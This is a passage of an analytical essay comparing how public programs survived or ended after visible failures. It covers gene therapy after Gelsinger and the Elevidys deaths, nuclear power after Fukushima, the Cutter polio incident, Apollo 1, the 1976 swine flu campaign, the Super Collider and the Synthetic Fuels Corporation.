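According to Varmus, the growth in trials had already slowed by mid-1999, though that year's total was a record. Only 3 of the 372 registered trials had reached the final stage of testing, and Patterson suggested calling the technique "gene transfer" until there was more evidence that it was a therapy.

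Even without Gelsinger's death, the field would have had poor carriers and few results to show its investors. The French trial was separate from Penn's, so the leukemia cases and the 2003 hold would almost certainly have happened too. Wilson's claim that trouble was coming is convincing, but it leaves out the public inquiry into missing reports, which might not have happened without the death. It also leaves out the stigma that Doudna remembers around the field's name, which may have discouraged young scientists, an effect that trial counts would not capture.

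### Safer carriers and the first approvals

Gelsinger's death also helped the field recover, because it led Wilson's laboratory to switch from adenoviruses to adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), a different family that provokes little immune response. The AAVs available at the time delivered genes inefficiently, but Wilson decided that improving them was a better bet than trying to make the more efficient adenoviruses safe. By 2009 his group had found 120 new AAVs and sent them to 700 investigators. Other researchers worked on the leukemia problem, and for blood cells many moved to lentiviruses, which also insert genes into chromosomes but are less likely to switch on a nearby cancer gene.

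The shift shows up in the trial database. AAVs were the carrier in 19 trials by January 2004 and in 155 by 2015. Lentiviruses, too rare in 2004 to have their own category, had been used in 134 trials by 2015.

The European Union approved its first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. Glybera was not a commercial success. The manufacturer wanted about 1.1 million euros per patient, and the French health authority declined to recommend it because the benefit was insufficient. In 2017 the FDA approved Kymriah and Yescarta, which alter a patient's own immune cells to attack blood cancers, and Luxturna, which uses an AAV to treat an inherited form of vision loss, according to *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?*. By the end of 2024, regulators had approved 55 gene therapy products, according to *The Era of Gene Therapy*. The trial database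 held 3,900 trials by March 2023, as *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2023* (2024) reports, more than four times as many as in 2004.

Some of the old problems remained after the field recovered. In 2018 Wilson warned that high doses of AAV had damaged the nerves and livers of laboratory animals.

### The Elevidys deaths

Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. It is given as a single infusion, uses an AAV called AAVrh74 as its carrier, and costs $3.2 million. In March 2025 Sarepta reported that a teenage boy had died after the treatment, and a second boy died later. Both had acute liver failure, and neither could walk. By July 18 the FDA (2025) had reports of a third fatal case of liver failure, in a patient who had received a different Sarepta treatment with the same carrier.

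A shared carrier made a common cause more likely, so the FDA put Sarepta's trials of related treatments on hold and asked the company to stop shipping Elevidys altogether. Sarepta had already stopped supplying it for patients who cannot walk. It first refused to stop all shipments but complied within days. At the end of July, after the FDA agreed, it resumed shipments for patients who can walk. That month it also accepted a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Approves New Safety Warning and Revised Indication for ELEVIDYS* (2025). On November 14 the FDA added the warning and limited the treatment to patients aged four and older who can walk.

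Whether a patient can walk may be a proxy for dose. Boys who can no longer walk are usually older and heavier, and doctors set the dose largely by weight, so these patients tend to receive more virus. That would fit Wilson's warning about high doses, but it does not establish why these patients' livers failed.

The reaction in 2025 was narrower than in 1999 or 2003, and one likely reason is that gene therapy had a longer record. In 2000 the United States had no approved gene therapy whose benefits regulators could weigh against a death. By 2025 AAV treatments had been on the market for years, so regulators could weigh three deaths after treatment with one company's products against that record. Duchenne is also fatal, so families and regulators may tolerate more risk than they would for a volunteer like Gelsinger, who was managing his illness and had nothing to gain medically.

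The restrictions were still in place in June 2026. The trade article *Sarepta Therapeutics Gains Revised ELEVIDYS Indication After FDA Adds Boxed Warning* (Singh Deo, 2026) described them as a precedent for other makers of AAV therapies. It is too early to tell from trial counts whether the deaths have deterred investors or volunteers. The FDA has also ordered Sarepta to study serious liver injury in treated patients further, which should give a better idea of the risk for boys who can still walk.

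## Fukushima and support for nuclear power

Regulators could limit each hold on gene therapy to one institute, one type of virus or one company's products, but after the Fukushima accident, every government with nuclear reactors had to decide whether a failure in Japan was evidence about its own plants. Some closed reactors within days, while others changed nothing. Pollsters questioned people in dozens of countries, so there is far more opinion data than for Solyndra or Gelsinger, although many of the figures for opinion before the accident rely on people's memories.

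### The accident and its causes

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The three reactors in operation shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and pumps have to keep it cool. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators. Fuel in all three reactors melted, and hydrogen explosions damaged three buildings over the next four days.

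The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 18,000 people, and the accident drove more than 150,000 from their homes, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* (2017). The agency counted no deaths from radiation, although the Japanese government later accepted that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. Some elderly patients died during the evacuation.

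*Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) compares four inquiries into the accident, set up by the cabinet, the Diet (Japan's parliament), a private group and TEPCO. The Diet's commission interviewed 1,167 people. Its report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), calls the accident "manmade" and blames collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

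The safety regulator, NISA, belonged to the same bureaucracy that promoted nuclear power. From 2006, both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity there. TEPCO took no protective steps, and NISA did not require any. TEPCO had also not reinforced the three reactors that melted down against earthquakes, as new guidelines required. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission called the relationship "regulatory capture," meaning that the regulator served the company it was supposed to control. The chairman also blamed Japanese habits such as reluctance to question authority, a claim that is much harder to check than the record of missed upgrades.

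Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, supervised commercial reactors throughout the country, so its weakness was a risk they all shared, and closing them all for inspection was reasonable. Its weakness was much weaker evidence about reactors in countries with other regulators.

In September 2012 Japan abolished the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which sits under the environment ministry rather than the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The NRA issued stricter standards in 2013, and every reactor needed the agency's approval to restart.

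### How far opinion fell

The largest estimate of the fall in support comes from Ipsos' *Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy*. The polling company reported in 2011 that global support had dropped from 54 percent to 38 percent, but it probably did not measure this by comparing two polls. According to *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time* (2022), a study of Japanese opinion, the poll covered 24 countries and found 62 percent opposed. Ipsos also reported that 26 percent of new opponents gave the accident as their reason. The numbers fit if this means 26 percent of all opponents:

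0.62 × 0.26 ≈ 0.16

The 16-point drop in support equals the share of people who said they had changed their minds. Ipsos therefore seems to have reached its figure of 54 percent for earlier support by adding these people to the 38 percent still in favor. This method would miss anyone who had moved from opposition to support.

Between March 21 and April 10, 2011, the polling network WIN-Gallup asked people for their current and earlier opinions of nuclear power. Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, analyzed the answers of 23,331 people in 41 countries and found that support had fallen from 51 percent to 46.5 percent. The fall ranged from 1 point in Colombia to 19 in Iraq, while support in Spain hardly changed. They left out Japan, where the accident happened, and Morocco, where support appeared to have risen by 20 percent.

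Here too, respondents reported their earlier opinions from memory. The interviewers asked what they thought now, then whether they had heard about the earthquake and the nuclear accident, and then what they had thought before. People usually underestimate how much their opinions have changed, but Latré and colleagues think these respondents were more likely to overestimate it, because the questions and the news coverage had just reminded them of the accident.

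Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, used polls from before and after the accident. They measured support for nuclear power as the share of people in favor divided by the share either in favor or opposed, so a country with 45 percent in favor, 45 percent opposed and 10 percent undecided scores 0.5. In 23 countries with polls between 1999 and 2012, the accident lowered this score by about 0.09. This was a large change, since the average had moved by no more than 0.005 a year between 2008 and 2010.

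The three estimated drops are about 16, 9 and 5 points, for different sets of countries and on slightly different scales. Bauer and colleagues argue that people exaggerate their change of mind when asked afterward, but that cannot fully explain the gaps, since the smallest estimate also relies on memory. The WIN-Gallup interviews may have come too early to capture the full reaction.

Fukushima affected opinion less than the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union. In the polls Bauer and colleagues collected, the median country's score fell by 0.33 after Chernobyl, 0.17 after Fukushima and 0.11 after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The Three Mile Island figure covers only 11 countries.

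### Why some countries reacted more strongly

Kim, Kim and Kim analyzed the WIN-Gallup poll in 2013, before Latré and colleagues did. They were surprised to find that support had fallen more in countries farther from Fukushima. It had also fallen more in countries with a less free press. The drop was smaller where nuclear power supplied a larger share of electricity. Kim and colleagues suggested that people far away had less information and were therefore more afraid.

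Latré and colleagues repeated the analysis with multilevel models, which account for the grouping of respondents by country. The poll had more than 23,000 respondents, but distance from Japan has only one value per country, so there were only 41 cases for testing its effect. Ignoring this can make chance differences between countries look like firm results.

In the new analysis, support fell more in countries closer to Japan, the opposite of the earlier result. The estimated effect in China was nearly twice that in Finland and four times that in Brazil. The size of the fall did not detectably depend on press freedom, whether a country had reactors, or the share of its electricity they supplied. Support also fell more in countries that were building new reactors, but this difference disappeared when the researchers excluded China and Russia.

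The distance result was also fragile, since it disappeared without China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. A few of Japan's neighbors reacted strongly, but elsewhere the reaction varied for other reasons and did not weaken steadily with distance. Support fell by 14 points in China and 12 in South Korea, where it had more room to fall because it had started at 84 and 87 percent. People there may have feared fallout. They may also have reconsidered reactors that their own governments were building or planning, which Latré and colleagues consider warranted where the risk of earthquakes or tsunamis was similar.

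Bauer and colleagues also tested Kim's explanation, using their historical polls for 28 countries, and found that distance had no statistically reliable effect unless they included Japan. Support did hold up better in countries with reactors, which conflicts with the results of Latré and colleagues. Bauer and colleagues suggest that people interpret a distant accident through their country's memory of earlier ones. Among the 11 countries with enough data, the sizes of the reactions to Chernobyl and Fukushima had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Italy reacted most strongly both times.

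With only 11 countries in the sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.96. The correlation also does not establish that memory is the cause, because a country with a strong antinuclear movement in both 1986 and 2011 would react strongly twice even if few people remembered Chernobyl. The evidence for other parts of the theory is less consistent. Bauer and colleagues expected a rise in support before 2011 to affect the reaction. It did, but the rise was associated with a slightly smaller fall in one group of countries and a much larger fall in another.

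These studies only partly explain the differences between countries. The best-supported result is that existing patterns within countries persisted, which agrees with Poortinga and Pidgeon's finding that people interpret bad news to fit the views they already hold.

### Britain and Japan

*Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) compared national surveys from before and after the accident. In Japan, 959 people were interviewed in January 2007 and 1,399 in July 2011. The British surveys covered 1,822 people in early 2010 and 2,050 in August 2011.

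| Survey answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: current rules are enough to control nuclear power | 19% | 9% |
| Japan: would support new plants if they were safer | 41% | 30% |
| Britain: fairly or very concerned about nuclear power | 54% | 47% |
| Britain: keep the number of plants the same or increase it | 46% | 44% |
| Britain: benefits outweigh risks | 38% | 41% |

Trust was already low in Japan before Fukushima, after a series of earlier accidents. In 1999, an uncontrolled nuclear reaction killed two workers at a uranium plant in Tokaimura. In 2007, fewer than one in five people agreed that the rules were good enough. Trust halved after Fukushima, a year before a parliamentary inquiry published findings that showed those doubts were justified.

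British opinion barely moved, and some answers became more favorable. The British trust figure had risen from 32 percent to 41 percent between 2005 and 2010, but nobody repeated the question in 2011. The 2011 survey was also online, while the earlier ones were face to face, which may explain why more people chose "don't know." Poortinga and colleagues suggest that some British people thought a similar accident was unlikely at home, and that the lack of radiation deaths reassured others. Press coverage may also have contributed, as Latré and colleagues cite research showing that many German and Belgian newspaper articles dealt with what the accident meant for their own countries, unlike in Britain.

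Concern in Japan later eased. The 2022 study surveyed 829 people in 2010, 1,102 in 2013 and 1,471 in 2016. The share who were concerned or very concerned about the safety of nuclear technology fell between 2013 and 2016, from 68.3 percent to 57.2 percent in Tohoku, the northeastern region that includes Fukushima, and from 66.5 percent to 54.9 percent elsewhere. According to the study, attitudes had almost returned to their level before the accident, but the 2010 survey did not include the question about safety, so the data show only that concern was falling.

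### Germany, China and Japan

Germany made the most drastic decision outside Japan. In 2011 the government permanently shut eight older reactors and ordered the other nine to close by the end of 2022. Chancellor Angela Merkel said that an accident in a country as technologically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. This argument is reasonable as far as it goes, because many people had blamed Chernobyl on Soviet design and management and could not dismiss Fukushima in the same way.

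The size of the accident's effect depends on which German policy would otherwise have continued. An earlier government had agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and under the resulting law the last reactors would have closed in the early 2020s. Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of 12 years in late 2010, months before the accident. The accident led Germany to give up more than a decade of nuclear output compared with the 2010 policy, but compared with the earlier law it mainly brought forward the closure of the older plants. Even without the accident, a later government might have reversed the extension, which the opposition had fought.

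Belgium also had a phase-out law before 2011, and after the accident its government dropped a ten-year extension for its three oldest reactors. Switzerland canceled plans for new reactors. Italy had given up nuclear power after Chernobyl, and in June 2011 its voters rejected a plan to bring it back.

After Fukushima, China suspended approvals for as many as 25 planned reactors and inspected every plant in operation or under construction. Inspectors finished by June 2011 and found no serious problems. Approvals resumed in late 2012, more slowly and only for designs that met new safety rules. China also lowered its 2020 capacity target from 80 gigawatts to 58 and held back plants at some inland sites. Nuclear capacity still rose from 12.8 gigawatts in 2012 to 26.7 in 2015, and from 2022 to 2025 the government approved at least ten new reactors every year.

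Chinese support for nuclear power fell by 14 points in the WIN-Gallup poll, about three times the average for the 41 countries, yet China kept building nuclear plants. Public opinion therefore cannot by itself explain policy after the accident. Protesters stopped a nuclear fuel factory in Guangdong Province in 2013, so opposition had some influence on the government, but it did not have to face voters as Merkel did.

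Japan's nuclear policy changed several times. In 2010 the government planned to raise nuclear power from 26 percent of electricity to nearly 50 percent by 2030. After the accident it closed all 54 reactors, some immediately and others as they came due for maintenance. The restart of two reactors in 2012 led to unusually large demonstrations. That September the cabinet announced a phase-out by 2040, then said within days that the policy would be flexible. In 2015 a new government set a target of 20 to 22 percent. By the end of 2016, only five reactors had restarted.

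### Gas, renewables and the cost of money

Before the accident, many governments and companies expected a "nuclear renaissance." In 2009 the NEA and the International Atomic Energy Agency projected between 511 and 782 gigawatts of world nuclear capacity in 2035. By 2016 they had lowered that range to between 418 and 683 gigawatts, a cut of 18 percent at the low end and 13 percent at the high end.

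The NEA attributes most of nuclear power's lost momentum to causes other than Fukushima. Cheap natural gas undercut it in the United States. Governments set ambitious targets for wind and solar power, demand for electricity was weak in many rich countries, and investors had avoided risk since the 2008 financial crisis. Nuclear plants are expensive to build and take decades to pay off, so owners who must sell power at uncertain market prices have trouble borrowing to build them.

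Comparing regions helps separate the effects of these causes from those of the accident. The United States required some safety upgrades after Fukushima but did not turn against nuclear power. Its nuclear projections still fell, because of gas and market prices. The NEA found no negative effect in the Middle East and Central and South Asia, where several countries expanded their plans. It concluded that the accident had directly changed the outlook mainly in Japan, Taiwan and some countries in Western Europe. In the six years after the accident, construction began on 33 reactors worldwide, and 38 new ones began supplying power.

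The NEA exists partly to help its members use nuclear power, so it has a reason to prefer explanations that leave the technology's reputation intact. It based its study on news articles, press releases and reports from member governments, and did not estimate what each country would have built without the accident. It also acknowledges that policy changes driven by the accident slowed nuclear development.

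The effects of the accident and of economics are also hard to separate, because the accident raised costs. New safety rules in China could add 10 to 20 percent to the price of a reactor. An investor who then chose a gas plant because it cost less would be responding partly to Fukushima. The NEA's conclusion still seems right for the United States and for most countries that kept building, but in Japan the accident was clearly the main cause.

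### Three Mile Island and the missing orders

The American nuclear industry is an earlier example of why timing alone does not establish cause. It was already in decline before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for the roughly three decades the United States then went without ordering a new reactor. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, when orders peaked, and only two in 1978. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, while construction costs and interest rates had risen.

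Bauer and colleagues cite research that dates the fall in American support for nuclear power to the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, and finds that the accident reinforced it. News coverage had become mostly negative by the late 1960s. In France and Sweden, by contrast, support rose after the accident, which suggests that the state of the national debate mattered more than the accident's severity.

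New safety requirements after the Three Mile Island accident made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to build, and utilities abandoned some of them. The accident probably helped keep orders for new plants at zero after 1979, but it cannot explain the earlier drop from about 40 to two.

### Fifteen years after Fukushima

Support for nuclear power recovered in some countries, partly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 cut gas supplies to Europe and raised energy prices worldwide. In February 2023 a poll by the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun found 51 percent in favor of restarting reactors and 42 percent against, the first majority in favor since the accident. Germany closed its last three reactors that April, a few months later than planned because of the gas shortage. A poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent of Germans thought the closure was wrong, but the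 reactors did not reopen. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in 2025.

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and opposition party leader Yuichiro Tamaki support nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). Tamaki pointed to higher energy bills caused by the conflict with Iran. In June 2026 the government planned to replace two to five aging reactors by the 2040s and as many as 14 in the longer term, as Prior (2026) reported in *Japan Moves To Rebuild Up To 14 Nuclear Reactors*.

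Yet only 15 of Japan's 33 operable reactors had restarted by July 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan*. Utilities have retired the rest of the original 54. Nuclear power supplied 9 percent of Japan's electricity in 2024, and the government wants about 20 percent by fiscal 2040. That could take 30 reactors, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026). Eight of the other 18 operable reactors have not applied to restart, so the regulator is not the only obstacle.

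Restarting a reactor can take years, as it did at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. The NRA approved upgrades to the plant's Unit 6 reactor in 2017, but in 2021 it barred the owner, TEPCO, from operating the plant because of security lapses. It lifted the ban in late 2023. The governor of Niigata Prefecture agreed to the restart only in November 2025, and the reactor started up in February 2026. Japan still had no lasting solution for its radioactive waste, a problem Yamaguchi (2026) described in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans*.

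The NRA has also refused reactors. In July 2024 it concluded that Tsuruga 2 did not meet its standards because an active fault runs under the site, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. In January 2026 it stopped reviewing two reactors at the Hamaoka plant after their owner, Chubu Electric, admitted falsifying data on earthquake resistance, according to the Renewable Energy Institute's *Japan’s Nuclear Power Targets from Impossible (2030) to Hardly Achievable (2040)*.

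The data scandal and delays at other reactors had set back the government's plans by September, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Atomkraftpläne geraten nach neuen Problemen ins Stocken*. But the NRA did not shut down the reactors that other companies had already restarted.

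## Programs that survived a visible failure, and programs that ended without one

After Fukushima, Germany gave up nuclear power and China built more of it. To compare the famous cases with others, the table sorts nine programs by whether they had a visible failure and whether they survived. A program counts as having survived if its government was still pursuing the same goal five years later.

| | Program survived | Program ended |
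|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | Polio vaccination after the Cutter incident (1955); Apollo after the launch pad fire (1967); gene therapy after Gelsinger's death (1999); US energy loans after Solyndra (2011); nuclear power in China after Fukushima (2011) | Swine flu vaccination (1976); nuclear power in Germany after Fukushima (2011) |
| No single visible failure | Most public programs in most years | Synthetic Fuels Corporation (1986); Superconducting Super Collider (1993) |

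Public programs survived, in weakened form, the two failures people cite most often: Solyndra's bankruptcy and Jesse Gelsinger's death in a gene therapy trial. The loan office that backed Solyndra lent little for a decade, and gene therapy lost ground to other research.

### The Cutter incident

Polio cases in the United States peaked at about 58,000 in 1952. On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine had worked in a large trial, and the government licensed six manufacturers the same day. The manufacturers made the vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde.

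Two weeks later the US Public Health Service learned of six vaccinated children with polio. All six had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California, and paralysis tended to begin in the injected limb. On April 27 the surgeon general, Leonard Scheele, asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and the company alerted its distributors within an hour. Eleven outside experts advised Scheele that the other companies' vaccine could stay in use. A smaller group then questioned all six manufacturers and became less confident. On May 7 Scheele recommended suspending polio vaccination nationwide.

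According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), 69 of about 409,000 people who received Cutter's vaccine had developed polio by late May, or 17 per 100,000. Of nearly 5 million people who received other companies' vaccine, 44 developed polio, fewer than 1 per 100,000, and some of them would have caught it anyway. Among children who received Cutter's vaccine in the school clinics, doctors reported 35 cases, compared with the 5 expected from past rates.

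Vaccinated children also infected other people. *The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955) linked 204 cases and 11 deaths to Cutter's vaccine. Only 79 of the patients had been vaccinated; 105 were relatives of vaccinated children and 20 were other contacts. Recent accounts, including *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, usually give 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths.

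Cutter's vaccine did most of the harm, but companies across the industry had trouble killing the virus. When investigators saw the companies' complete records, they learned that tests had often found live virus after the point at which formaldehyde should have killed all of it. The government had asked only for records of batches the companies wanted to sell, so its reviewers never learned how many others the companies had discarded. The reviewers had some warning, because in March 1954 four of the first six experimental batches had failed safety tests, two in the government's laboratory and two in the manufacturers' own. By later accounts, Bernice Eddy, a scientist in the government laboratory, also found that some of Cutter's vaccine paralyzed monkeys, but the advisers who recommended licensing never heard about it.

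TIME's *Cutter Verdict* reported that the Public Health Service blamed its own inadequate safety tests as well as the company. Treanor (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book, lists several causes, including the manufacturers' incomplete understanding of the process for killing the virus. Because some of these problems were not specific to Cutter, stopping every company's vaccine was a sound response. One batch from another maker, Wyeth, also came under suspicion, although repeated tests never found live virus in it.

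Inspectors visited the factories one at a time, and on May 13 the government cleared the first company, Parke Davis. By May 27 all six had accepted stricter testing rules. Vaccination resumed within weeks, but supplies were short. In the six weeks after the new rules, the government released about 1.8 million doses, compared with about 9 million before the rules.

Congress responded by spending more. President Eisenhower urged it to give the states $28 million to buy vaccine, and the *Poliomyelitis Vaccination Assistance Act of 1955* became law on August 12, three months after the suspension. *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1956* (Nathanson, Hall and colleagues, 1957) reported that Americans received more than 70 million injections that year, and estimated that at least two-thirds of children aged five to nine had been vaccinated.

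Nathanson and colleagues also checked whether the vaccine was causing paralysis again. They found 229 paralytic cases within 30 days of an injection, about one for every 300,000 doses. If the vaccine had caused them, they should have clustered between the 4th and 11th days, as 88 percent of the early Cutter cases had. Of the cases in the first 15 days, 53 percent fell in that window, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Polio was common enough that some vaccinated children would fall ill by coincidence, and without this kind of test each could have looked like another Cutter case.

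By 1961 more than 85 percent of schoolchildren aged 5 to 14 had received three doses of polio vaccine, according to *Fighting through the Fear* (Distillations, 2023), which attributes parents' willingness mainly to fear of the disease. The vaccine's benefit over a summer was also large compared with its risk. In preliminary New York figures for 1955, 4 of every 100,000 vaccinated children developed paralytic polio, against 21 of every 100,000 unvaccinated children.

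### Signs of lasting damage

The program did lose some trust because of the incident. People began to ask whether other vaccines were safe, according to *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, an archived Centers for Disease Control (CDC) page. *A Vaccination Scar*, a set of preliminary slides by Fairley, Jones and Rosé, looked for effects decades later. Counties with at least one Cutter case were about 19 percentage points more likely than others in the same state to report a flu death among children under five between 1968 and 1978. The difference was about 6 points for people over 65.

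Mistrust of vaccines is a weak explanation for the larger difference, because healthy young children did not routinely get flu shots in those years. Larger counties are also more likely to record at least one death of any kind, and adjusting for population may not have fully removed that effect. Lasting mistrust should have most affected deaths from diseases covered by routine childhood vaccines, but the differences in those deaths were not statistically significant.

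Massachusetts, where officials held the program back, is better evidence of harm. The state had the worst polio epidemic in its history in 1955, with 3,844 cases by late November. TIME reported that the state's advisory committee refused to let state authorities use the vaccine without more convincing evidence of safety, even after the vaccine had apparently been found safe nationally. Private doctors could give it, but the committee's tone discouraged them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *State Polio Committee Balks at Resuming* (1955). The virologist John Enders, who had shared a Nobel Prize for growing poliovirus, said that the decision was not permanent and that he expected the vaccine to succeed.

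If vaccination worked as well in Massachusetts as it appeared to in New York, the pause probably left some children paralyzed who could have been protected. Nobody can say how many, because there might have been too little vaccine to keep up with the epidemic anyway. The committee had the same national evidence as every other state, so the size of the failure cannot explain why it waited longer.

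### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire in their capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. They were due to fly the first crewed mission of NASA's program to land people on the Moon 25 days later. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, so nylon netting and other materials burned very fast. The hatch opened inward, and the rising pressure held it shut.

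NASA appointed a review board the day after the Apollo 1 fire. Its chairman ran a NASA research center and most of its members worked for the agency, so some in Congress doubted its independence. The board reported about ten weeks later that it suspected faulty wiring but had not identified the exact ignition source.

Engineers could fix the capsule without knowing exactly what had started the fire, because less oxygen, less fuel or a quicker escape would have made it less deadly. They designed a hatch that opened outward within seconds, replaced flammable materials and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air on the launch pad. Apollo 7 carried the next crew into space on October 11, 1968, about 20 months after the lost mission's planned launch. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, meeting President Kennedy's deadline.

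NASA had also kept from Congress a critical review of the company building the Apollo capsule. Samuel Phillips, the general who directed Apollo, had reviewed the company in late 1965 and found serious delays and cost overruns. NASA treated the review as confidential between the agency and its contractor. Senator Walter Mondale brought it up at a hearing after the fire, and NASA's leaders handled the questions badly. The Senate committee later faulted NASA for not telling Congress but concluded that the problems Phillips found had not caused the fire.

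NASA's budget shows no sudden loss of support after the Apollo 1 fire. Congress gave the agency about $5.25 billion for fiscal 1965, $5.18 billion for 1966 and $4.97 billion for 1967, all before the fire. It then gave $4.59 billion for 1968 and $4.00 billion for 1969. The cuts deepened after the fire, but the Vietnam War was also taking more money, and Apollo needed less as contractors finished its rockets. The deeper cuts fell heavily on plans for what would follow the Moon landings. The fire may have made those plans easier to cut, but NASA was already an obvious target because its largest project was nearing completion.

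### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In early 1976, swine flu broke out at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, hospitalizing 13 soldiers and killing one. Scientists thought the virus might resemble the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress funded it. Insurers would not cover the manufacturers, so in August Congress also made the federal government responsible for injury claims.

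Injections began on October 1. Later that month three elderly people died soon after getting their shots at a Pittsburgh clinic, and several states paused vaccination. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, and the states resumed, so the campaign survived this first scare.

The next setback ended the 1976 U.S. swine flu vaccination program. By December, doctors had reported an unusual number of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system damages the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials stopped the campaign on December 16, after about 43 million people had been vaccinated. Later studies estimated about 1 extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

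The polio program had done more harm for its size than the swine flu program. Cutter's 204 cases come to nearly 4 per 100,000 across all 5.4 million people the program had vaccinated by late May 1955. The two programs differed mainly in their benefit. Swine flu had not spread beyond Fort Dix, so in December 1976 even a tiny risk from the vaccine outweighed any protection it gave. Restarting the swine flu program would have made sense only if an epidemic had appeared.

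Offit has called the campaign "ill conceived", according to Discover's *Why Americans Fear They're Playing Vaccine Roulette*. Outside reviewers commissioned by the next health secretary objected that officials had decided in March both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone, without planning a point at which to reconsider. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, argued in 1976 for storing the swine flu vaccine until an epidemic began.

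The nerve disorder ended the 1976 flu vaccination campaign, but the campaign would probably have lapsed by spring anyway because there was no epidemic. Federal vaccination as a whole continued, and in 1977 the new administration began a drive to raise childhood vaccination rates. Whether the failure ended the program depends on whether "the program" means one winter's flu shots or all of the government's work on vaccines.

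### Two programs that ended without a disaster

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, a ring 54 miles around beneath the countryside south of Dallas. Its estimated cost rose from about $4.4 billion when President Reagan approved it in 1987 to about $11 billion by 1993. Most of the hoped-for contributions from other countries never came.

Some physicists opposed the Superconducting Super Collider from the start. James Krumhansl, a materials physicist who later headed the American Physical Society, told Congress in 1987 that it would be too costly, and others feared that it would take money from smaller projects. The House voted to end it in 1992, but the Senate saved it. In June 1993 the House voted again to end it, 280 to 150, one day after sparing the planned space station by a single vote. Congress canceled the collider that October,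 after about $2 billion had been spent and 14 miles of tunnel dug. The project had had no deaths or magnet explosions, but the deficit was large and the Cold War, which had helped justify such projects, was over.

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, after two oil crises, to help companies make fuel from coal and oil shale, and gave it about $20 billion to start with. Its purpose depended on expensive oil, but the average price that American refiners paid for crude fell from about $35 a barrel in 1981 to about $27 in 1985, and the projects looked steadily worse. The corporation approved only a handful of them. Its managers also faced ethics complaints, and the administration had never much liked it. Conservatives who disliked subsidies and environmentalists who disliked synthetic fuel worked together to close it. Congress withdrew most of its remaining money in December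 1985, and it shut the following April.

The corporation's place in the table is debatable because the industry had a large public failure in the corporation's last year. In August 1985 the companies behind a coal gasification plant in North Dakota defaulted on a loan of about $1.5 billion, which the Department of Energy, not the corporation, had guaranteed. The default was nearly three times the size of Solyndra's, yet few people outside the energy business remember it. Falling prices had already weakened the case for synthetic fuels, and the default gave opponents another argument for closing the corporation when they were already close to succeeding.

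### Comparing the five

| | Polio vaccine, 1955 | Apollo, 1967 | Swine flu, 1976 | Super Collider, 1993 | Synthetic fuels, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Six weeks, by the agency that licensed the vaccine, with outside experts | Ten weeks, mostly by NASA staff | Weeks, by the agency running the campaign; outside review later | No single event; audits of cost | No single event |
| Could the cause be isolated and fixed? | Yes, through stricter tests | Spark never found, but the main hazards removed | No, the mechanism was unknown | Costs kept rising | No, oil prices were outside its control |
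| Did people want the result? | Strongly | The White House and Congress did; the public was divided | Less each week without an epidemic | Mainly physicists and Texans | Less as oil got cheaper |
| Had anyone hidden facts? | Companies had not reported discarded batches | NASA had not shared the 1965 review | No major concealment | Disputes over cost estimates | Ethics complaints |
| Were organized opponents waiting? | Few | Critics, but few who would cancel the landing | Individual critics, no strong campaign | Yes | Yes |

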